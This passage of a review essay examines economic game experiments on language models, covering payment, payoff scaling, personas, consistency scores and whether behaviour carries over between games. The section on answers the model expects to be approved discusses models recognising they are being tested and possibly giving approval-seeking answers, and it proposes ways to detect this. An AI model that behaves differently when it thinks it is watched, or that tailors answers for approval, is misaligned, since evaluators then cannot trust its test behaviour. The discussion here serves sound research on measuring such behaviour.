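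The comparison with economic theory is limited because economists can list every assumption they make about *homo economicus*, whereas a language model's output also depends on assumptions that the researcher didn't specify. If simulated employers prefer experienced applicants, the reason may be the wage or something the model inferred about the firm from the existence of a minimum wage. Horton's defence is therefore a stronger argument for exploring possible consequences than for estimating the size of an effect.

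Reproducing human choices with personas does not show how common a preference is. Without instructions, the most advanced model in Horton's study always chose the option with the largest total payoff. To reproduce human choices, he needed a mixture of about 52% selfish, 32% efficiency-minded and 15% fairness-minded simulated players. These proportions came from the human choices, so the match cannot count as independent evidence for them. Independent evidence would require testing the same mixture on new games, as in Manning and Horton's study.

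## What do payoffs mean to a player that receives nothing?

Experimental economists seldom rely on instructions alone to give participants a goal, so they pay them according to the points they earn. A person who earns 30 points goes home with more money than one who earns 10, which gives the researcher some reason to think that the points influenced the person's choices. A prompt can tell a language model to maximise its points, but the model receives nothing however many it earns.

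### Induced values

The economist Vernon Smith explained why payment gives an experimenter control. People bring private motives to a laboratory, such as curiosity, boredom or a wish to please. The experimenter cannot observe these motives, but she can outweigh them with money. Suppose she promises a buyer 7 dollars for every token he brings back. The token is worthless in itself, but a buyer who likes money will now pay up to 7 dollars for it. Smith called his account induced-value theory because the promised payment induces the token's value. The theory depends on four conditions.

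Nonsatiation means that participants always prefer more of the reward to less. This is a safe assumption for money, but for a model's points it has to be tested, for example by offering 10 points or 5 when the choice affects nobody else. Some models may fail. In Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when rejecting the offer would have given it 40. Passing shows that a model reliably picks the larger number, which is enough for a test of skill, but it doesn't show that the points outweigh other influences on the model.

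Salience means that the reward depends on the participant's own moves, under rules that the participant understands. A model can understand the rules, which comprehension questions can check, but its reward can't depend on its moves because it receives none. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a model that declined to take part in an earlier experiment because it could not "accept tokens as payment".

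Dominance means that the reward outweighs everything else that might affect the choice. If people are bored or want to look generous, the experimenter can raise the pay until it matters more. With a model, the experimenter can only write a larger number. The competing influences on a model are its training as an assistant, its persona, and the order of the options. Payoff-scaling experiments help to show whether larger numbers override these influences.

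Privacy means that participants know only their own payoffs, so neither envy nor kindness can affect their choices. This is the easiest condition to meet with a model, because the experimenter can leave the other player's payoffs out of the prompt. But experimenters break this condition on purpose in the dictator game, the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma, because concern for the other player is part of what they study.

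When people play for money, generosity costs them some of it, so a dictator who gives away 28 of 100 dollars ends up 28 dollars poorer. A model loses nothing by giving away 50 of 100 points, so its answer is closer to a person's statement about what they would do than to a gift.

The nearest equivalent to payment is training, in which a score changes the model's parameters. An experimenter could train a model on the points it earns, but that would create a tendency instead of measuring one the model already had.

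### Does the promise of payment matter?

Researchers disagree about whether to mention payment. Of twelve published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four described a hypothetical payment, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. Wang and colleagues recommend including the usual payment rules to keep the prompt comparable with human experiments, but they expect that removing them would change little. They argue that payment is meant to discourage untruthful answers, which models are less likely to give. They overlook the other purpose of payment, which is to make generosity costly. Training can also lead a model to favour agreeable answers without any intention to mislead.

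One study tested how payment rules affect GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open-weight models. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two accounts, or between itself and another player, at exchange rates that changed from round to round. The researchers scored from 0 to 1 how well the choices fitted a single consistent set of preferences. With a payment rule in the prompt, the models' average scores were between 0.953 and 1.000. Removing the rule made no substantial difference, although larger stakes lowered the small Qwen model's score.

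This is weak evidence that payment rules don't matter, because a model can get a perfect score even if it ignores the payoffs. If it answers "50 and 50" in every round, whatever the exchange rates, it always spends the same share of its budget on each account, which is a consistent preference. Wang and colleagues also ran dictator, ultimatum and public goods games, where payment could affect generosity, but they did not vary the payment rule in those games.

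### How people respond to real money and larger stakes

Wang and colleagues describe the human evidence on real and hypothetical payment as inconclusive. Experiments with lotteries, rather than games, do show one clear difference. Foster cites Holt and Laury (2002), who found that people became more cautious when real prizes grew, but not when hypothetical prizes did. An experiment with hypothetical payment can therefore miss an effect that real money would produce.

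More is known about how the size of real stakes affects play. Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran the ultimatum game with 916 people in villages in northeast India, where wages were low enough for the researchers to afford relatively large stakes. The sums ranged from 20 rupees, about 1.6 hours' pay, to 20,000 rupees, about 1,600 hours' pay. With larger sums, proposers offered a smaller share and responders were less likely to reject low offers. The average offer was 19%, about half the usual figure, but the instructions were designed to encourage low offers. According to a later meta-analysis, the sample was too small to settle how people in general respond to stakes.

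Other experiments suggest that the size of the stakes has modest effects. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh et al., 2026) summarizes evidence that dictators and ultimatum proposers give a slightly smaller share as real stakes grow, and that responders reject fewer offers when stakes are very high. Contributions to public goods hardly change. More generally, higher incentives reduce the variation between people more often than they shift the average.

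### Multiplying every payoff by ten

In theory, a change of scale should make no difference at all. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let *q* be the probability that the other player cooperates. A player can expect

3*q* from cooperating, and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* from defecting.

If the experimenter multiplies every payoff by ten, the player can expect 30*q* from cooperating and 10 + 40*q* from defecting. Both amounts are ten times as large, so defection is still better.

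The same argument works for any game and any positive multiplier *c*. The expected payoff from an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Multiplying all the payoffs by *c* multiplies every such sum by *c* and leaves their order unchanged. Each player's best reply to any strategy is therefore the same as before, and so are the equilibria, including those in which players randomise. (A fitted logit parameter does change with the scale, so researchers should compare the choices themselves.)

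The argument assumes that the payoffs include everything the player cares about. Suppose again that exploiting a cooperative partner feels like a loss of 3 points, and that this feeling stays the same size when the payoffs change. In a single round, the player's best choice then depends on the scale:

| Payoffs multiplied by | Expected value of cooperating | Expected value of defecting | Cooperation is better if |
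|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3*q* | 0.1 − 2.6*q* | *q* is above about 3% |
| 1 | 3*q* | 1 + *q* | *q* is above 50% |
| 10 | 30*q* | 10 + 37*q* | Never |

A player with a stable dislike of exploiting others cooperates less as the stakes rise, because cooperating means giving up more points. A model may therefore have a stable disposition even if its behaviour changes when the payoffs are rescaled. The change does show that the model isn't simply maximising the points in the prompt. If the dislike of exploiting others is fixed, it should have the most influence when payoffs are smallest, which researchers can test.

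### Stakes in yen

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025), in *Homo-silicus*, repeated a human experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues. In the original, 162 Japanese students each played 30 single-round prisoner's dilemmas without learning the results. In each game, a player had 100, 200 or 400 yen and could keep it or give it to the other player, who received double. Students cooperated less when more money was at stake, but only when the same person faced different stakes. Yamagishi and colleagues called this "moral bargain-hunting", meaning that people behaved well when it cost them little.

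Polachek and colleagues put three games, one for each stake, into a single prompt and collected 400 replies from each of four models. In early trials the models had misidentified the payoffs, so the final prompt stated them in a table. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 defected almost every time at all three stakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated slightly more at 400 yen than at 100, the opposite of what the students did.

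The order of the games mattered more than the stakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, whichever stake came first. GPT-3.5 Turbo's cooperation rate fell from 75–85% to 20–30% over the three games. The researchers used four different orders. If they had presented only increasing stakes, they would have seen cooperation fall as the money grew, and could have mistaken an effect of order for a humanlike response to stakes. These models are all old, but the same mistake is possible with any model that makes several decisions in one conversation.

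### Stakes in rupees

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reports a larger test based on the Indian experiment. The test gave ten models the original four stakes and a new stake of 200,000 rupees. Each model played as proposer and as dictator, with a stated wealth of either 0 or 493 rupees, and answered 150 times in each of the 20 conditions. The table gives the average ultimatum offer for stakes up to 20,000 rupees.

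| Player | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more than it gave as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original study | 19% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
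| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the stakes rose, but its offers were too low for the comparison with people to be very informative. In a regression over all the stakes, most models showed a slight downward trend, weaker than the human one. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human average almost exactly, but its offers rose and fell irregularly as the stakes increased. A researcher using it in place of human participants would have predicted the average offer well but misjudged the effect of raising the stakes. Most models also offered less when the prompt gave them some initial wealth, although initial wealth had no significant effect on people's offers.

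The last column is meant to measure strategic reasoning, since only a proposer faces the threat of rejection. Polachek and colleagues conclude that five of the ten models failed to distinguish the two games. However, the prompts differed in more than the threat of rejection. Both included advice that the smallest offer would earn the player the most, but the ultimatum prompt also included a long argument that a responder should accept any positive amount. A model that followed this advice could offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood that the responder could refuse. DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing as dictator and most often offered a single rupee as proposer. Polachek and colleagues compare it to *homo economicus*, but it may only have been following the advice in the prompts.

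The instructions for human players promised that earnings "will be paid to you, in cash, in private". Copying this sentence keeps the prompt close to the original, but the promise is false when the player is a model. Economists normally avoid deceiving participants because people who suspect deception may stop treating the payoffs as real. A model's training data can also make the promise implausible, so the sentence may reveal that the situation is an experiment without making the reward more effective.

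The standard prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. When the researchers repeated this instruction near the end, seven of the ten models offered more. The repetition added no information about money or the responder, so the increase was an effect of presentation. This is a reason for caution about the smaller differences in offers between stakes.

### Five models and ten scales

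The experiments in yen and rupees changed amounts that mean something to people. Han and colleagues tested the scale itself over a much wider range, multiplying the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. Each of five commercial models played against a copy of itself in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. One line of the prompt described each player as cooperative or selfish. The experiment produced 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

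The prompt described a criminal interrogation and stated the payoffs as penalties, which each player had to minimize. The table shows each model's lowest and highest average cooperation rates across the ten scales, and how many percentage points higher its cooperation rate was with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one. At the two smallest scales, no penalty is larger than 1.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation rate | Persona effect, two smallest scales | Persona effect, eight larger scales |
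|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% and 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% and 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% and 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% and 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% and 91% | −44 | −30 |

Chance would produce some gap between the highest and lowest rates even if the scale had no effect. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times, and the shuffled data rarely or never produced gaps as large as those observed. The models' rates also moved in different directions, so their average varied by only 15 points, compared with 64 for Grok, and reporting only the average would have hidden most of the effect.

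Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales. A fixed dislike of exploiting others could explain the students' behaviour but not Grok's, because it would produce the opposite pattern. The results also count against dominance, because penalties of up to 10,000 did not reliably outweigh a one-line persona, which changed Qwen3's cooperation by 68 points on average at the larger scales.

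Much of the change occurred at or below the original scale, where payoffs become fractions. Han and colleagues suggest that models may process fractions differently because payoffs below 1 are rare in their training data. The number of decimals is probably not the cause, at least for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Writing three decimals instead of two moved its cooperation rate by about 1 point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 moved it by almost 10 points. Other possible explanations they mention are differences in post-training, a distorted version of human responses to stakes, and the parts of the prompt that don't change with the scale. Their experiment cannot separate these.

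Foster obtained more stable results in matching pennies with base prizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 dollars. When he raised the prizes tenfold, no model's average choice moved by more than 4.4 percentage points. Some individual conditions varied more, but without a clear trend. The two studies are compatible because Foster used no fractions. Ordinary whole numbers may be safer in experiments, but researchers still need to try more than one scale.

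### Did the models read the penalties as rewards?

The negative persona effects suggest another explanation, which Han and colleagues did not test. At the original scale, these are the penalties for the row player and the column player:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Player chooses B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player who wants a low penalty does better with A whatever the partner does, but both players prefer two Bs to two As, so B is the cooperative action. If a model mistakes the penalties for rewards, the table is still a prisoner's dilemma, but A becomes the cooperative action. B earns more whatever the partner does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), and both players prefer two As to two Bs. A model that misreads the table and obeys a selfish persona will choose B, which the program records as cooperation.

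Misreading would therefore produce the reversed persona effects in the table. The mistake is plausible because the Arabic and Chinese prompts stated penalties but told the player to maximise a reward. But these two languages can't fully explain the reversal. Even if Qwen3's persona effect was −100 points in both, it would have to be about −85 in the other three to produce the average of −91 at the smallest scales.

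An earlier study by many of the same researchers, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), found signs of the same problem when it compared three payoff scales in English and Vietnamese. GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, and Mistral Large defected more as they grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent trend, but at the smallest scale in Vietnamese it seemed to be maximising its penalties. Huynh and colleagues suspected that it had misunderstood the size of the numbers.

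Han and colleagues confirmed that the program scored the moves correctly, but they did not test whether the models understood the game. A researcher could ask each model, in a separate conversation, whether a result of 2 is better for it than a result of 6, repeating the question at every scale and in every language. Stating the payoffs as rewards would be another test. Without such tests, the results show that behaviour depends on scale, but Grok's 91% cooperation rate is not reliable evidence that it is willing to cooperate.

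### Answers that the model expects to be approved

Payment also discourages human participants from giving the answer the experimenter seems to want, since a participant who shares money to look generous takes home less. A model loses nothing by giving that answer, so the payoffs don't counteract any tendency it has to do so.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a more serious problem when the payoffs are hypothetical. Many game prompts make recognition easy. Foster's prompt contains the phrase "a decision-making study", and the rupee prompt also identifies the task as one. In the audit for *The PIMMUR Principles*, models recognised nearly all experiments with these two games.

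In its written reasoning in the rupee experiment, DeepSeek-R1 identified the ultimatum game, although the prompt did not name it. It recalled that people in studies sometimes reject low offers and that proposers often offer 30% to 40%, and it used these results when considering an offer of 4 or 5 of the 20 rupees. This doesn't establish that it was seeking approval, because a proposer who wants to earn money also has to consider whether the responder will refuse.

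Polachek and colleagues conjecture that several models offered more than people did because their training data emphasises fairness, which makes them default to socially desirable answers. High offers are consistent with this, but the experiment did not vary whether anyone would approve of the answer. It is also not obvious whether seeking approval would raise or lower offers, because the approved answer could be an even split, the textbook equilibrium, or the minimum offer that the instructions recommended. A model could also arrive at any of these without reasoning about being tested.

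The format of the question may also reveal what an experimenter expects. When Wang and colleagues replaced a free choice of number with a list of 21 options, behaviour changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons across four models and five game decisions. They note that a list may help a model infer the purpose of an experiment, but it may also trigger recall of text from its training data. Their test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

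All of this evidence is indirect. To isolate evaluation awareness, a researcher could place the same decision and payoffs in an ordinary work task and vary only one sentence, which tells the model either that a reviewer will read its decision or that nobody will. In a separate conversation, the model would estimate the probability that the task is a test. If cooperation rises when the model is told to expect a reviewer, it is responding to expected approval. If cooperation changes only when the whole scenario changes, framing explains the result equally well.

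### Deployed models act on text as well

Like a model in an experiment, a model that negotiates for a company receives and produces text and isn't paid. One could therefore argue that hypothetical payoffs don't weaken research on models, even if they weaken research on people.

The argument is correct that real consequences can affect a model's move only if its input contains evidence of them. Suppose an experimenter gives a model the same prompt in two conditions but pays a human partner according to the model's moves in only one. The model has no information that distinguishes the conditions, so its choices can differ only by chance.

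A deployed model often has such evidence. An agent that buys supplies may see a customer's budget, earlier invoices and the confirmation of each order, while a game prompt usually contains a few lines about points. The agent also spends a customer's money, whereas the prompts in yen and rupees tell the model that the earnings are its own. A model might accept a poor deal for itself and still bargain hard for a customer. The reply therefore answers the objection that the model isn't paid, but researchers still need to show that the text in the experiment resembles the text on which the model will act.

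How much the missing payment matters also depends on the claim being tested. Points are enough to test strategic skill. Hypothetical choices can also support a claim about a disposition, as long as the claim is about how the model acts on descriptions of payoffs and does not treat giving away points as a sacrifice.

When a study claims that a model can stand in for human participants, the difference between real and hypothetical payment still matters, because the human data usually come from people who were paid. A fairer first comparison would use people who answered the same hypothetical question as the model. If the model matches these people but not the paid participants, it may be reproducing what people say they would do, which is useful for a survey but not for predicting behaviour when money is at stake.

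An experiment could have real consequences even though the model itself would still receive nothing. A researcher could give an agent a small real budget, let its moves determine what human partners earn, and allow it to check the account after each round. A second group of agents would use an exact copy of the system, except that the account would be simulated and the agents could tell. A difference between the groups would show how far choices in simulated games can mislead researchers about behaviour with real consequences. Foster paid nobody, and Han and colleagues had each model play only against a copy of itself, so neither study can provide this comparison.

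## Does behaviour in one game predict behaviour in another?

To call a model cooperative is to predict how it will act in situations nobody has tested. If a model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma fits that description, it should also contribute in a public goods game and cooperate when an ordinary task gives it a similar choice.

Psychologists check a claim of this kind by repeating the test, comparing it with other tests and looking at behaviour outside the test. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that different tests of the same trait should agree (convergent validity) and that tests of different traits should agree less, even if they share a format (discriminant validity).

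### More runs or more framings?

Repeating one prompt many times is the easiest check, but it only shows how stable the answer to that prompt is. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement that Cronbach and others developed, separates this kind of stability from stability across versions of a test. Suppose a researcher puts several models through the same game in *f* framings, with *r* runs in each. The reliability of the models' average scores is

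*R* = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × framing)/*f* + V(residual)/(*f* × *r*)].

V(model) is the variance of the models' long-run averages. V(model × framing) measures how much the effect of framing differs between models, and V(residual) measures how much results vary across repeated runs of the same prompt.

In an invented example, cooperation rates measured from 0 to 1 have variances of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.01, or standard deviations of 20, 24 and 10 percentage points.

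| Design | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 runs in one framing | 30 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 runs in one framing | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| One run in each of 7 framings | 7 | 0.80 |
| 3 runs in each of 10 framings | 30 | 0.86 |

With 30 runs in one framing, reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.0003), or about 0.40. Further runs shrink only the last term, which is already negligible. Spreading the same 30 runs over ten framings reduces the middle term to 0.006 and raises reliability to about 0.86. The middle term can be large in practice. Changing from prose to bullets lowered cooperation by 75 points in GPT-5.2 but by only 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2.

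*R* describes how well a test separates models. A framing that raises every model's cooperation by 20 points leaves the ranking and *R* unchanged, but it makes any statement about a model's own cooperation rate less certain. *R* also depends on which models the researcher includes, because adding one that almost always defects increases the variance between models. The framings also have to represent the situations the claim covers, so ten business stories can't support a claim about how models treat friends.

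Low reliability also hides links between games. If the errors in two tests are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

If two games measured exactly the same trait, their scores would correlate at only 0.40 if each game had a reliability of 0.40, and at 0.86 if each had a reliability of 0.86. A researcher who tests each game in one framing therefore can't conclude from a weak correlation that the games measure different things.

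The small number of models also limits these comparisons. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with true values from about 0.01 to 0.69. Even that range assumes that the models are independent, and several versions from one company are not.

### When two tests of fairness disagree

The errors in two tests are not independent if both use the same format. A model that prefers the first option on a list will carry that preference into every game with a list, and its scores will then agree for a reason that has nothing to do with the trait. Campbell and Fiske's design detects this by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods. Suppose researchers measure generosity and caution in many models, once with a game for points and once with a story about work. These correlations are invented:

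| Scores compared | Pattern that supports "generosity" | Pattern that suggests an effect of format |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity in the game and in the story | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Generosity and caution, both in the game | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Generosity in the game, caution in the story | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In the last column, a model's generosity in the game predicts its caution in the same game better than it predicts its generosity elsewhere. A researcher who ran only the game could not have noticed this.

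*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies these criteria to models that play assigned characters. The researchers measured six facets of personality in 75 personas and compared three pairs of methods, which gave 360 tests across 20 combinations of model and persona design. Two methods agreed on the same facet significantly better than chance in 99% of tests. This agreement was stronger than the correlations between different facets measured by different methods in 79% of tests, and stronger than the correlations between different facets measured by the same method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68%. Respectfulness met them in every test, while intellectual curiosity and creative imagination were much harder to separate from other facets.

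This result shows that a model can play a character consistently across formats. But the researchers wrote the differences between characters into the prompts, so the result is not evidence that a model has such traits without a persona.

Tests of the same trait sometimes disagree in game experiments that give the model no persona. In their study of payment rules, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each role in the ultimatum and dictator games 100 times. As dictator, it always gave away half of the $100. As responder in the ultimatum game, it was always willing to accept $1. GPT-4o looks strongly committed to fairness as dictator but indifferent to it as responder.

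A standard model of fairness shows how serious the conflict is. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt suppose that a player who gets *x* when the other gets *y* values the result at

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

Here α measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and β how much they dislike having more. A dictator who already keeps at least half gains 1 by keeping another dollar but widens the gap by 2, so splitting evenly is best only if β is at least 0.5. A responder who accepts 1 dollar ends up 98 behind, so the offer is worth 1 − 98α, which is at least 0 only if α is about 0.01 or less. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so GPT-4o's two choices do not fit their idea of inequality aversion.

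Both choices fit a player who gives generously and never punishes anyone, or an assistant trained to be agreeable. "Inequality-averse" would therefore be the wrong name for the disposition, even though the dictator game alone suggests it. GPT-4o is an old model, and the comparison would be easy to repeat with a current one.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimated these two parameters for several models from dictator-style choices. Most models favoured equal splits, and the estimates implied a stronger aversion to inequality than in similar experiments with people. But when the researchers masked the social context, choices shifted from equal splits towards larger payoffs for the model itself. The estimates describe how the models divided money when another person was visibly involved, and should not be used to predict choices in a task that describes the other party as an account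 or a department.

### Choices that fit together

Economists can also test whether a player's choices are consistent without first deciding what the player should want. They ask whether any single ranking of outcomes could explain all the choices, an approach called revealed preference. Suppose a player divides 100 points with someone else in each of two rounds. In the first round, a point is worth 1 dollar if the player keeps it and 2 dollars if the other person receives it. In the second, it is worth 2 dollars if the player keeps it and 1 dollar if the other person receives it.

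| | Points kept and given | Dollars for player and other | Points needed for the other round's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1** | 80 and 20 | 80 and 40 | 80 |
| **Round 2** | 20 and 80 | 40 and 80 | 80 |

In each round, the player could have had the other round's outcome with 20 points left over. The first choice implies that the player prefers 80 and 40 to 40 and 80, and the second implies the reverse. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions of this kind, including longer cycles over many rounds.

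The economist Sydney Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how severe the contradictions are. It is the largest share of each budget that an analyst can count while still finding a ranking that fits the choices. A score of 1 means some ranking fits all the choices. In the example, the index is 0.80 because the contradiction disappears once the budgets shrink to 80 points.

This index is the consistency score that Wang and colleagues used in their 25-round test of payment rules, with 100 simulations per condition. When a model divided its points between two accounts, only one account, chosen at random, would pay out, so that version tested choices about risk. Each cell gives the score for risk first and for sharing with another player second:

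| Model | One question at a time | All 25 questions in one prompt | List of 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

In comparable experiments, people's consistency scores average between 0.88 and 0.98 for risk and between 0.86 and 0.97 when another player is involved. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were therefore more consistent than people usually are, and all four models were far more consistent than simulated players who chose at random. The two small models' scores fell by 0.10 to 0.24 when they had to answer all the questions at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that this format gives a model less opportunity to reason step by step.

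A list of options also lowered the small models' scores. The list's coarseness can't explain the decline, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose from the same list and their scores barely fell. At most, a coarse list can force a consistent player slightly away from its preferred division. Wang and colleagues recommend asking one question at a time and letting the model choose a number freely.

The advice about dialogue raises a problem for interpreting the high scores. When the questions came one at a time, each prompt contained the earlier questions and the model's answers. A model could be consistent just because it followed the pattern of its previous replies. Putting all the questions in one prompt doesn't rule this out, because the model still has its earlier answers in context as it writes the next. A researcher would have to ask each question in a new conversation to find out whether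 the same ranking appears each time.

Even then, consistency would not establish a stable preference. An even split in every round also scores 1. A model can also rank outcomes consistently under each prompt but differently between prompts. Suppose it keeps every point in a story about business and gives every point away in a story about friends. Each set of choices scores 1 separately, but pooling them, with the two exchange rates above, lowers the score to 0.50.

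The effects of personas in the same study fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues tried 14 personas that differed in gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. None significantly changed any model's consistency score, but they changed behaviour in the games in about 36% of 280 comparisons, and in 52% of those involving the ultimatum game responder. Occupations had more influence than the other characteristics. Personas can therefore change a model's behaviour without making it less consistent, so a score pooled across prompts tests stability better than the average of separate scores.

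### From one dilemma to another

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) directly tests whether preferences carry over between games. It uses three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8 27B) and three dilemmas, each with 10 tokens per round for up to five rounds. The first is a two-player public goods game. In the second, a collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. In the third, a common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

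The partner was a simple program whose rule the prompt disclosed, so the models did not have to guess how it would play. All three games also had an environmental outcome, which the prompt reported separately from the tokens. Abels and colleagues assumed that a model values a result at

*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *e*|*X* − *Y*| + *vE*.

*X* is the model's own earnings, *Y* the partner's and *E* the environmental outcome. *m*, *e* and *v* are the weights the model places on money, inequality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. The researchers estimated these weights together with several sources of error, such as planning only one round ahead, repeating the previous move or choosing at random. If they had not accounted for these errors, a model that plans badly could look selfish.

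The models also took 15 short tests of preference, most of them established tests for people. With no persona, the models' results on these tests conflicted with their results in the games. In the tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and the partner's, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.5, and a high weight to the environment. In every game, *a* was close to zero and the environmental weight was lower.

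Suppose that a contributed token returns 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and that a model cares only about money, giving weight *a* to its partner's payoff and 1 − *a* to its own. The model loses 0.6 by contributing a token, so contributing is worthwhile if 0.8*a* > 0.6(1 − *a*), which means *a* must be above 0.43. A model with an *a* of 0.5 should therefore give everything, while one with an *a* near zero should give nothing. Abels and colleagues used short tests to make such predictions for the last round, when there are no future rounds to plan for. In all three games, every model earned more for itself than predicted.

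Several features of the design could have produced this gap. Some of the short tests involved support for real environmental causes, for example by retiring European emission permits, whereas the games represented the environment as a number of units. A model may also respond to a request to divide money as a question about fairness, and to a game with rounds and a partner as something to win. The experiment used one wording per game, so it can't distinguish a change of preference from an effect of how the tasks were worded.

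Transfer from one game to another worked better. For this test, Abels and colleagues gave the models personas with known priorities, such as caring only about the partner's earnings. Weights estimated in one game correlated with weights estimated in another about as strongly as the personas' intended weights did, and sometimes more strongly. They then used all their estimates from one game, without adjustment, to predict choices in another. In most cases these predictions were at least as accurate as those from a perfect planner with the persona's intended priorities. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions for both of the other games.

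This is the clearest positive evidence that behaviour in one game can predict behaviour in another, but it comes from models that were given personas. The personas created most of the differences that the estimates had to track, and the same persona text appeared in every game. Even so, the estimates were not always consistent across games. The average estimate for a persona that cared only about the environment was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but 0.42 in the resource dilemma. Without personas, all three models had nearly the same *a* in every game, which leaves almost no differences between models to predict.

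Transfer can also occur without a preference, if a model has learned one way to play a category of games. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, proposes this for the Qwen2.5 family. In his public goods games, the models cooperated more when the number of rounds was indefinite than when it was fixed, but they did not defect in a last round that the prompt had announced. He infers that they responded to the type of game and ignored their position in it. His evidence comes from one family of older models, and he cites a benchmark of 25 models in which the models did defect at the end. Researchers could separate the two explanations by fitting a model's preferences in one game and then predicting its play in a second game that looks similar but rewards the opposite move.

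### Do models act as they describe themselves?

Asking a model about itself takes far fewer resources than running games. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in five tasks. The self-reported traits were stable but did not consistently predict behaviour. Agreement was close to chance for small and medium-sized models and sporadic for the most advanced ones. Where a trait predicted behaviour, the direction often differed from the human pattern. The main exception was the Qwen family, whose self-descriptions consistently agreed with one measure of honesty.

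One possible reason for the gap between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour is that questionnaires for people ask about things a chatbot never does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tests this with a questionnaire written for language models, and still reports a gap. The researchers compared each model's answers with ratings of 2,500 replies to behavioural prompts. Models that served as judges did not rate models from their own company, and the researchers added measures that don't involve a judge, such as reply length and the number of disclaimers.

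*AI Psychometrics* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. The questionnaire answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 passed most of its checks, including those for discriminant and predictive validity. Only Llama 2 failed the check for convergent validity, and the newer model in each family did better than the older one. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because questionnaire answers can correlate strongly with each other even if none of them predicts what a model does in a task.

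Preferences between particular things may predict behaviour better than broad traits do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed advanced models to compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and to rank 36 of them directly. The rankings from the two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

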